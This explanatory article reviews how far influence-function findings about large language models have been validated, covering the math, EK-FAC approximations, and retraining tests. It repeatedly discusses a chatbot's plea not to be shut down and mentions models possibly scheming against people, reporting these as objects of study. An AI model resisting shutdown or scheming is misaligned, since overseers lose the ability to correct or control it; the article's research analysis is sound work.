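# How far influence-function findings about large language models have been validated

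## What is an influence function, and what does it estimate in a language model?

An influence function is a statistical formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers set during training. From the training passages with the highest influence scores, they concluded that larger models generalize from text more abstractly related to what they write, and that a chatbot's plea not to be shut down comes from imitating similar scenes in its training text rather than from sophisticated planning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) added that simple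 mathematical reasoning draws on documents that demonstrate a procedure, and seldom on documents that contain the answer. Whether these claims are true matters to safety researchers because it affects how they would correct a model's behavior and predict its abilities. Developers might deal with a plea copied from fiction by changing the training text, but a plea that served the model's own goal would be far more serious. A model that has learned general methods can solve problems that appear nowhere in its data, so its abilities are harder to predict than those of a model that recombines old passages.

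### Loss, gradient and log-probability

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters on a huge body of text so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probability. The loss on a training sequence measures how badly the model predicts it, and is the sum, over its tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.05 and a log-probability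 of about −3.

The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training computes this gradient for a batch of text, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

In this literature, a query is a prompt together with the completion whose probability the researcher wants to explain. Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, then score 512-token sequences of pretraining text by how much each would raise it. The sequences with high scores are called influential. The scores cover only pretraining, but many of the completions came from a chatbot that had been fine-tuned and was larger than any of the four models the team scored. A high score can therefore help explain why a pretrained model could produce such a reply, but not why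 the finished chatbot produced it.

### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from robust statistics into machine learning. They asked how a prediction would differ if one training point had been absent. Retraining without each point in turn would answer this but require an infeasible amount of computation, so they instead let the point's weight in training vary continuously.

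Suppose a model has $N$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and let $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ be its average loss over them at parameters $\theta$. Add an example $z_m$ with a small weight $\epsilon$. The best-fitting parameters now depend on $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{J}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

This is the response function. Each original example has weight $1/N$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon=1/N$ amounts to adding one copy of $z_m$, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ to removing an existing copy.

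At the best fit the objective is flat, which means its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon=0$ that derivative has two parts. Moving the parameters changes $\nabla\mathcal{J}$ at a rate given by the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and raising $\epsilon$ brings in the new example's gradient directly:

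$$\mathbf{H}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The implicit function theorem justifies the step, provided that $\mathbf{H}$ has an inverse. The chain rule then carries the shift in the parameters over to any smooth quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a completion:

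$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The influence is the negative of the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian, and the training example's gradient. Multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the predicted change in $f$.

The negative of the training gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the training passage more probable. The inverse Hessian stretches that move where the rest of the data constrain the parameters weakly and shrinks it where they constrain them strongly. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The query gradient measures how much the resulting move raises the completion's log-probability. A passage therefore scores high if fitting it slightly better also makes the completion more probable.

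The order of computation makes the method practical. A researcher multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once, and then each training sequence needs only one gradient and one dot product, with no retraining.

### A worked example with one parameter

A simple example is a model with a single parameter $\theta$, fitted by least squares to the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta-z)^2$, and the best fit is the mean, 4. Suppose we add the number 10 with weight 1/3, the same weight as each of the other three. The quantity of interest is $\theta$ itself, so the query gradient is 1. The Hessian is 2, the second derivative of $(\theta-z)^2$. At $\theta=4$, the gradient of the loss on the new number is $2\times(4-10)=-12$. The influence is therefore $-1\times\tfrac12\times(-12)=6$. Multiplying by the weight of 1/3 gives a shift of 2, so the formula predicts a new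 fit of 6.

An exact refit gives the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 10, which is 5.5.

The two differ because the influence formula is linear in $\epsilon$ and the true response is not. Here the true response is $\theta^*(\epsilon)=4+6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. Its slope at $\epsilon=0$ is 6, which is the influence, but it flattens as $\epsilon$ grows because the new number adds curvature as well as pulling $\theta$ upwards. The influence formula keeps the old curvature of 2. With the 10 included, the curvature is $2+\tfrac23=\tfrac83$, and dividing the weighted pull of 4 by $\tfrac83$ gives a shift of 1.5, to the true value of 5.5. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that a step using the updated curvature (a Newton step) has no error when the loss is quadratic. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every change to the data, and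 influence functions are used to avoid that computation.

The formula underestimates the effect of deleting an example, which is the opposite error. If we drop the 6 from the original three numbers, the formula predicts a fit of 3.33, but refitting gives 3.

This error is smaller when the example makes up a smaller share of the data. With 3,000 numbers averaging 4 instead of three, adding a 10 moves the mean by 6/3,001, and the predicted change is 6/3,000. A single 512-token sequence is a tiny share of a pretraining corpus, so for one document the straight-line approximation is a minor problem compared with the derivation's other assumptions.

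### Why neural networks break the derivation, and the PBRF

The derivation requires that one unique set of parameters fits the data best and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. They have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. If the toy model's output were the sum of two parameters, any pair adding up to 4 would be a best fit, so the Hessian would have a direction of zero curvature and therefore no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. Away from an optimum, the equation that opened the derivation is false, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

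Practitioners had patched the formula by adding a damping term and by swapping the Hessian for a better-behaved relative. The patches give a matrix with an inverse, but they also change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the patched formula does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Written for an added example, as Grosse and colleagues use it, it is

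$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathcal{L}_i}\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)}_{\text{keep the outputs}}+\underbrace{\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)}_{\text{fit the example}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2}_{\text{keep the parameters}}$$

where $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the point where training stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on input $x_i$.

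The first term replaces the original training loss. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds a linear extrapolation from the old ones. It is never negative and is zero when the outputs have not changed, so it penalizes any change in the model's predictions on its training data. For the usual losses, Bae and colleagues describe it equivalently as the training error with the trained model's own predictions in place of the true labels. The middle term rewards a better fit to $z_m$, in proportion to $\epsilon$. The last term penalizes distance from the trained parameters, with damping strength $\lambda$.

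With $\epsilon=0$ only the two penalties remain, and $\theta^s$ minimizes both whether or not training had converged, which gives the derivation the minimum it needs to start from. In the toy example, suppose training had stopped early, at 3 instead of 4. Continuing to train on 2, 4, 6 and 10 would move the model's output by 2.5, to 5.5, but 1 of that 2.5 would have happened without the 10, because further training on 2, 4 and 6 alone would have reached 4. The proximal Bregman objective replaces the targets 2, 4 and 6 with the model's own output of 3. Ignoring damping, its minimum is the mean of 3, 3, 3 and 10, which is 4.75, and the whole move of 1.75 is due to the 10.

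Running the same derivation on this new objective gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters near $\theta^s$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains why the inverse now always exists. The loss is convex in the outputs, so $\mathbf{G}$ has no negative curvature, and adding $\lambda$ in every direction makes the curvature positive even where $\mathbf{G}$ is flat.

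### EK-FAC: making the inverse affordable

$\mathbf{G}$ has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), a compressed form that they fit once per model and reuse for every query.

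The compression first ignores all curvature between layers, which leaves one square block per layer. Grosse and colleagues also consider only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token's representation separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treat the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed, and acknowledge that this probably misses some influence.

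The blocks are still enormous. An imaginary layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, and its block has 16 trillion entries. But for a single token, the gradient of the layer is the product of two short lists: the 1,000 activations coming in, and the 4,000 gradients arriving at the outputs. K-FAC, an older method on which EK-FAC builds, summarizes the two lists separately, as if they were statistically independent. It computes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $\mathbf{A}$ from the activations and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix $\mathbf{S}$ from the output gradients, and approximates the block by their Kronecker product, the large matrix made by multiplying every entry of $\mathbf{A}$ by the whole of $\mathbf{S}$. Storage falls to 17 million entries. Better still, the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so only the small matrices need inverting.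 (The output gradients in this calculation come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, since under that sampling the average matches $\mathbf{G}$.)

The independence assumption is crude, and the eigenvalue correction removes some of the resulting error. A curvature matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. K-FAC estimates each eigenvalue by multiplying one from $\mathbf{A}$ by one from $\mathbf{S}$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared size of the sampled gradients in that direction. The imaginary layer has 4 million eigenvalues, one per parameter. Grosse and colleagues compute them from gradients summed over all the tokens of a sequence, so that the eigenvalues reflect correlations between tokens, though they acknowledge that the eigenvectors may still be wrong. It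 is less clear how much the correction helps in practice. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used plain K-FAC for their tests on small models because, in their experience, the correction did not clearly improve attribution.

Finally, damping adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the inversion. Inverting means dividing by the eigenvalue, so without damping, it would multiply the gradient along a direction with curvature 0.001 by 1,000, and any error there would dominate the result. With $\lambda=0.1$, the multiplier is about 10. Because $\lambda$ is also the strength of the last term of the PBRF, changing the damping changes the target. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue. They tested their EK-FAC scores against the PBRF, but did not examine how well the PBRF captures training.

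### Reading a score

Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence score as the change in the completion's log-probability from adding one copy of the sequence to the training data. Exponentiating the score gives the factor by which the completion's probability changes. A score of 0.1 multiplies the probability by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, a score of 1 by about 2.7, and a score of −0.1 by about 0.9.

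The multiplier applies to the probability of the whole completion, which is usually tiny. A completion with a log-probability of −20 has a probability of about 2 in a billion, and a training sequence that scores 0.1 for it raises that to about 2.3 in a billion. Grosse and colleagues rarely found scores above 0.1, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. Since the completions had log-probabilities far below −1, they inferred that the completions they examined came from the combined effect of many training sequences rather than a handful.

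Influence is still concentrated in a small share of sequences. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of the sequences scanned accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. They also scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences for most experiments, so they probably missed some more influential ones.

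Long completions have more log-probability that can change than short ones, so raw influence scores are hard to compare across queries. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability, measured in nats. For example, a score of 0.1 for a 20-nat completion becomes 0.005 per nat. They use these normalized scores to compare reasoning with factual recall. The scores must be converted back before they can be compared with the raw scores of Grosse and colleagues.

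### Removing one example, removing a group, and the PBRF

Researchers use the word "influence" for estimates of three different quantities, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Koh and Liang set out to approximate leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting a single example, training again, and comparing the results. In a strictly convex problem such as regularized logistic regression, the starting point of the second run doesn't matter. But in a neural network, a run from a fresh random start can settle on different parameters from a run that resumes at the trained ones. The influence formula is local, so it is closer to the resumed run. The effect of deleting one document from a large corpus is also so small that the randomness of training can hide it, and Sindlinger and colleagues count this sensitivity to randomness among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out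 retraining as a standard.

Leave-group-out retraining deletes a whole set of examples, such as every document on some subject. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of the deletion as the quantity of interest after retraining without the group, minus its value before. The standard estimate adds up the members' individual scores, so it counts near-duplicates twice. If the toy model gets two 10s instead of one, the summed influences predict a fit of 8, but refitting gives 6.4. Koh and colleagues describe a similar problem with deletion, where removing one member of a cluster may barely change a model, because the model can still learn the same thing from the rest, while removing all of them changes it a great deal. Pretraining text is full of such clusters, since popular facts and stock phrases turn up in many documents.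 A thousand similar pages can therefore each have a low score but a large effect together.

The PBRF describes how the finished model would change, without retraining from scratch, if it were adjusted to fit one sequence slightly better while its predictions and parameters stayed near where they were. Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks came from this difference in what is being estimated, and comparatively little from numerical error. The PBRF leaves out effects from earlier in training, so it can miss a document that might have helped a network acquire an ability early on but has almost no effect on it by the end. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, the internal mechanisms that carry out a computation, and wholesale rearrangements of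 what a network represents.

The claims about abstraction, procedures and pleas against shutdown concern how whole kinds of text affected the model over the course of training, so the natural test is to remove or add a group of documents and retrain. The scores behind the claims approximate the PBRF for one sequence at a time. To infer the claims from these scores, a researcher has to assume that a small adjustment to the finished model is a fair guide to the whole training run, and that the scores of single documents can be added to estimate the effect of a group. Even if both assumptions hold, the researcher still has to judge what the top-ranked documents have in common. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a document may score high for a query because the two share some other feature that tends to occur alongside the property the researcher had in mind.

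## How did the 2023 study of a 52-billion-parameter model check its influence estimates?

Grosse and colleagues never retrained a language model to check their influence scores. They compared the scores with the PBRF on small networks and on the smallest of their four language models. On the largest, they measured the error from only one of the method's shortcuts. Beyond that, they relied on reading the top-ranked sequences, with some help from crowdworkers.

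### Four models and 29 queries

The four pretrained models have about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The team published 29 queries, chosen for variety. Seven complete a simple factual sentence, such as "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". Six continue a famous passage, and five solve a problem in arithmetic, physics or programming. Six more show a chatbot talking about its own goals or plans, as in the plea against shutdown. The other five are two translations between English and Mandarin, a coded message, a prediction about technology, and a joke answer in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada.

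Many of the longer queries came from conversations with the larger, fine-tuned assistant at Anthropic, where the team did the work. Because the influential sequences changed so much with model size, the team was not sure how far its conclusions applied to the assistant.

### Choosing what to search

Scoring a sequence requires computing one gradient, so scoring the whole corpus would cost as much as pretraining for each query, which the team estimated at millions of dollars.

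The team's first remedy was to filter sequences with TF-IDF, an old search technique that gives rarer words more weight. In the team's version, each query token adds its weight to a document's score if the document contains it at least once. The weight is about 4.6 for a token found in 1 percent of documents and about 0.7 for one found in half of them. The team computed influence only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores for each query.

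This filter tends to discard passages that share a theme with the query but few of its words, which were the passages the team most wanted to find. It also makes queries hard to compare, since their influential sequences can differ only because the filter let different text through. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the approach unworkable because of this bias.

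The second remedy was to share the work among queries. A training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query, so the team could compute it once and compare it with many query gradients held in memory (about 50, according to Grosse). Each query gradient is as large as the model, so they stored a rank-32 approximation, which replaces a large matrix with 32 pairs of lists of numbers. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed gradients matched scores from the full ones so closely that the team called the error negligible. This test did not check whether the full scores were correct.

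Batching let the team scan unfiltered text, and they used the text filter to decide how much to scan. They estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten that scored at least as high as the top ten from the filtered set. For most queries they needed about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. This standard is modest, since the scan only had to do as well as a search the team had rejected. It also gives no upper limit on how many higher-scoring sequences the unscanned text contains.

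The published examples still include results from the filtered search, such as one of the three passages that the paper's opening figure shows for the largest model and the plea against shutdown.

### Agreement with the PBRF

The main accuracy check compared EK-FAC scores with the PBRF, the effect of fitting one example slightly better while staying close to the trained model. The team began with networks small enough for the PBRF to be computed accurately, trained on two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each network, they picked a random test point and estimated the influence of 500 random training points on its loss. They computed the PBRF by minimizing its objective with Adam, a standard training algorithm, until it converged. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the PBRF values, which equals 1 when one set rises in exact proportion to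 the other. They did this for ten test points and averaged the correlations.

They ran two other estimators for comparison. One was the plain dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, which ignores curvature altogether. The other was LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang had used. LiSSA never builds the curvature matrix. Starting from a gradient $v$, it repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I-\alpha(\tilde{G}+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

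where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. After enough rounds, $\alpha r_j$ settles at the gradient multiplied by the inverse. Take one parameter with a curvature of 2, damping included, and let $v=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$. Each round halves the last value and adds 1, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. Multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.5, which is 1 divided by 2. Each round costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of rounds, which have to be run again for every query.

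On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster over several queries, so the compression seems to lose little accuracy. EK-FAC's accuracy surprised the team, since K-FAC came from research on faster training, and Grosse recalled that they had first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline. Because both methods approximate the same formula, their agreement is not evidence that the formula is right. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) examines which of the approximations does the most damage, and notes that some of those in K-FAC and EK-FAC are specific to optimization.

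The team then repeated the comparison on one language model, with 810 million parameters, using five queries: the plea against shutdown, a plan for making paperclips, a physics question about a bullet, and two factual sentences. The three methods ranked in the same order, but this time the reference values were themselves approximate. The team could not be confident of minimizing the PBRF objective accurately for a large model, so they ran many Adam steps and used the result.

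The researchers concluded that their estimates "closely align with the PBRF" and then analyzed the larger models. Five queries and 500 training points are thin support for that step. The published examples come from the very top of a ranking of 10 million sequences, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 5 percent chance of including even one sequence from the top 0.01 percent. A good correlation over such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the top ten are in the right order, or belong there at all. The choice of statistic also matters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports tests of EK-FAC with both Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The trends were similar, but the Pearson figures varied more, and the paper's main results use Spearman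 because researchers read the rankings.

For a query outside the five, a word problem about a babysitter's pay, the top-ranked sequence on the 810-million-parameter model was a text about German politics, with a score of 9.9. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the text would make the worked answer about 20,000 times more likely. The next five sequences were mostly program code and website source, all with scores above 4. These scores are almost certainly errors, even though the PBRF comparison went well on the same model.

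The team also compared the sequences each estimator ranked highest, using 100,000 sequences and the same small model. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 of the plain dot product's top 50. For the plea against shutdown, the dot product's top result was a craft tutorial, while EK-FAC's was a speech about the 300 Spartans that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the query. EK-FAC clearly did better, but the comparison measured success by shared words, which a text search would also have found.

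### The extra approximation at 52 billion parameters

EK-FAC takes more memory than the layers it describes. The imaginary layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, but its two sets of eigenvectors take 17 million numbers and its eigenvalues take 4 million. For the 52-billion model, the team reduced the memory needed by splitting each of the matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ into two blocks and ignoring all correlations between the blocks. This would reduce the total for the imaginary layer from 21 million numbers to 12.5 million.

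The study measured the effect of splitting the matrices only on the 810-million-parameter model. Over five queries, the resulting scores correlated slightly less than perfectly with those from the version of EK-FAC that had been tested against the PBRF, and memory use fell substantially. The 52-billion-parameter model, which supplied most of the striking examples, is 64 times the size of the only language model with a PBRF comparison, and its scores rely on this additional approximation. They may be just as accurate, but the study did not test that.

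### The famous-passage test

The team wanted to know whether the assistant's answers were copied from training text. The text-matching filter suits this question because a copied passage shares many words with its source. They examined numerous answers and found no sentence copied whole and no paragraph that followed the flow of ideas in a training passage.

Failing to find copied text is weak evidence that a model isn't copying unless the method can detect copying, so the study tested its method on cases where copying was certain. It used six queries that continue well-known texts, including the Gettysburg Address, Hamlet's soliloquy and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, and scanned unfiltered training data. For all six, the most influential sequences contained the exact passage. For such queries, the top 100 sequences all contained near-identical copies, at every model size.

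The study's clearest check, which has a definite criterion for success, uses text that the corpus repeats many times word for word. It shows that the method can find such copies, but not that it can find a passage with the same theme in different words, which the claims about abstraction require. The team also acknowledged that a model might memorize in subtler ways that they could not detect.

In this test on the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring copy of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the highest-scoring copy of Tolstoy's line scored only 0.009, which means one more copy would raise the line's probability by less than 1 percent. This is probably because the model already predicts the line almost perfectly, so another copy would change little. The model surely knows the line because of the copies as a group, even though each one scores low.

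### From ranked lists to printed examples

The published examples are not simply the sequences with the highest scores. The team noticed that sequences whose influence sat on very few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they set a rule to remove them. They split each sequence's score into a contribution $a_t$ from each token and computed

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

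The ratio is 1 if all the influence falls on one token and about 0.04 if it is spread evenly over 512 tokens. The team treated any sequence with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious. Two equally influential tokens give 0.71 and three give 0.58, so the rule removes sequences in which one or two tokens account for nearly all the influence.

The study used a fixed numerical rule to remove some sequences from its results. This is better than choosing by eye, but Grosse and colleagues adopted the rule because the sequences looked wrong, and removing them makes the remaining list look more sensible. They acknowledged that such sequences might reflect either an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence. The per-token influence estimates are also rough. For the query about water, the simple measure highlights "of" in the top sequence, while two more careful measures highlight "water" and "hydrogen".

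The team did not always show the top-ranked sequence in the main figures. For the word problem about selling clips, they skipped five sequences on the smallest model because these only repeated tokens such as "add", and they showed the second-ranked sequence on the largest model. They showed the third-ranked sequence for a binary-search program and the fourth for the paperclip plan. The captions disclose each choice. The appendix prints the skipped sequences for the largest model, along with the top ten for the plea against shutdown and the top five for the paperclip plan, so readers can check these cases. In the first two cases, the omitted top results for the largest model were still mathematics or code. However, the main figures are only illustrations, and readers can't use them to work out how often a top-ranked sequence resembles its query.

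### What the crowdworkers saw

Through the company Surge AI, the team sent crowdworkers six of the most influential sequences for each of seven queries. It published the answers for three model sizes (810 million, 6.4 billion and 52 billion parameters), covering 126 pairs of query and sequence. The workers summarized each sequence and described in a sentence how it related to the query. The team reported that the workers found a majority of the sequences relevant.

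The paper does not mention showing the workers any random sequences. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how often they would have found a connection with a random page from the corpus. Workers were also encouraged to find connections: they were told that the excerpts came from a chatbot's training data, that experiments suggested the excerpts "may have influenced" how it handled the query, and that some connections might be subtle. They could still answer that a text was completely irrelevant, and they often did.

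Many of the connections they did report are thin:

| Query | Model | Sequence | Connection the worker gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet fired into the sky | 52 billion | Photographers' use of light | Photographers take "shots" |
| The first US president | 52 billion | An article on *Doctor Who* | Both mention a "first" |
| The babysitter's pay | 810 million | Code for a website login | Dollar signs in the code |
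| A binary-search program | 6.4 billion | A Dutch article on an electric car | Car models named with letters and numbers |

The published tables include the sequences that the 2/3 rule would remove. This explains some of the oddities, and it means the tables show the raw ranking more faithfully than the figures do. For the question about the first president, only two of the top six sequences for the largest model stated that George Washington was the first.

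Comparisons between models are more reliable. The workers saw only the texts and the instructions, so they had no reason to favor the larger model. For the babysitter problem, they called five of the six sequences from the smallest model unrelated, and none of the six from the largest. Generous labeling can't easily explain that difference. However, the comparison uses six sequences per query, and it shows that the two rankings differ without showing that either is correct.

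### How much one sequence can explain

The study's own statistics are a reason not to read much into any single example. The team fitted several curves to the scores of the 500 highest-scoring sequences out of about 5 million. For most queries the best fit was a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A follow-up test on eight queries ruled out a power law for two and was borderline for a third.

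For three of the queries, including the plea against shutdown, the tail fitted to the influence scores is so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite. If such a tail continues beyond the scanned data, a search of ten times as many sequences should find a top score more than three times as high. The sequences the paper calls the most influential are only the most influential of those the team scanned.

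The top 1 percent of sequences held 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence on the 22-billion-parameter model. In a scan of 10 million, that is 100,000 sequences, far more text than anyone read, so the ten at the top of a list may not be typical of the thousands below them. The team suspected that the percentages understate the concentration. If many sequences raise or lower the probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but a total that counts only positive influence includes half of this noise.

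### What the team left untested

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) says the team did not retrain the model because repeating this for each change to the data would take too much compute. Grosse and colleagues added that influence functions do not approximate retraining without one example anyway. Both are fair reasons not to retrain a 52-billion-parameter model to test single documents, but weaker reasons not to remove a whole category of text and retrain a small model, which would have tested the claims more directly. The team also based its finding about word order on influence scores alone, as Grosse noted in the talk. Sindlinger and colleagues, who did retrain small models with selected text removed, object that earlier evaluations at the scale of pretraining only assumed that influence functions work as intended.

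The calculation itself also has limits. It leaves out the attention layers, and it treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters. The team pointed out that this linear treatment cannot represent learning that requires several parameter matrices to change together, such as the formation of induction heads, the attention circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

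The analysis also covers only pretraining. Fine-tuning is harder to analyze with influence functions because many parameter settings fit the small fine-tuning dataset, and which one the model ends up with depends on the training algorithm, which influence functions do not model. Grosse said the team ultimately wants to understand fine-tuning, because if language models ever start scheming against people, the cause will probably be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective.

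## Do influence scores predict what happens when a language model is retrained?

Grosse and colleagues left this question open. Other researchers have since tested it by retraining models, first very small networks and later open language models (whose weights anyone can download) with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of the language-model tests cover fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset. Fewer cover pretraining, although the claims about abstraction, procedures and shutdown are about that stage.

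### Early failures on small networks

Koh and Liang's evidence that the formula works for a deep network came from a single network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result held more widely. They began with a network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The network was small enough that they could compute and invert the Hessian exactly. For the test point with the highest loss, they took the most influential sixth of the training points. They removed each one, continued training from the fitted parameters, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones.

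The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. The researchers used the exact matrix inverse, so approximating it could not explain these failures. They attributed them to curvature, because a linear estimate soon becomes inaccurate where the loss surface bends sharply. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, even the retraining results were noisy.

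Two years later, Bae and colleagues split the mismatch into five parts. They started from full retraining and turned it into the influence formula in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

| Source of mismatch | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | The damping term holds the parameters near their trained values |
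| Non-convergence gap | The model's own outputs replace the training targets, which takes out the effect of simply training for longer |
| Linearization error | A straight-line estimate replaces the exact solution |
| Solver error | An approximate method such as LiSSA replaces the exact matrix inverse |

In the earlier toy model, further training would have produced a move of 1 even without the new number, and this move is the non-convergence gap. The formula's prediction differs from the refit by 0.5, which is linearization error.

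For each model, the team deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times, and measured how far the network's outputs shifted at each step. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two, and the non-convergence gap was the largest in a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard language dataset. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation of influence estimates with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Correlations over 20 deletions are rough, but the difference is too large to be chance.

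The two teams agree that weight decay helps, but they disagree about the effect of network size. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error fell as networks got wider and saw no strong relationship with depth. It is therefore hard to tell from these small networks how the estimates would behave in a model with billions of parameters.

### Two ways to test a score

Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the model, so most later tests delete many examples together.

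In a removal test, the researcher ranks the training data by influence on a query, deletes the top-ranked examples, retrains, and measures how much less probable the query's completion has become. The test needs a control run that deletes the same number of randomly chosen examples, since any deletion may change the model a little. Some researchers also do the reverse and repeat the top-ranked examples in the training data. Removal tests check the part of the ranking that people read, but a successful test shows only that the top-ranked examples matter as a group, not whether the scores are right within that group or further down the list.

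The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests influence scores more broadly. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, 1 percent of it, and retrain the model once without each subset. They add up the influence scores of the dropped examples to predict the change in the query's loss, then measure the actual change in the retrained model. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes across subsets, usually averaged over many queries.

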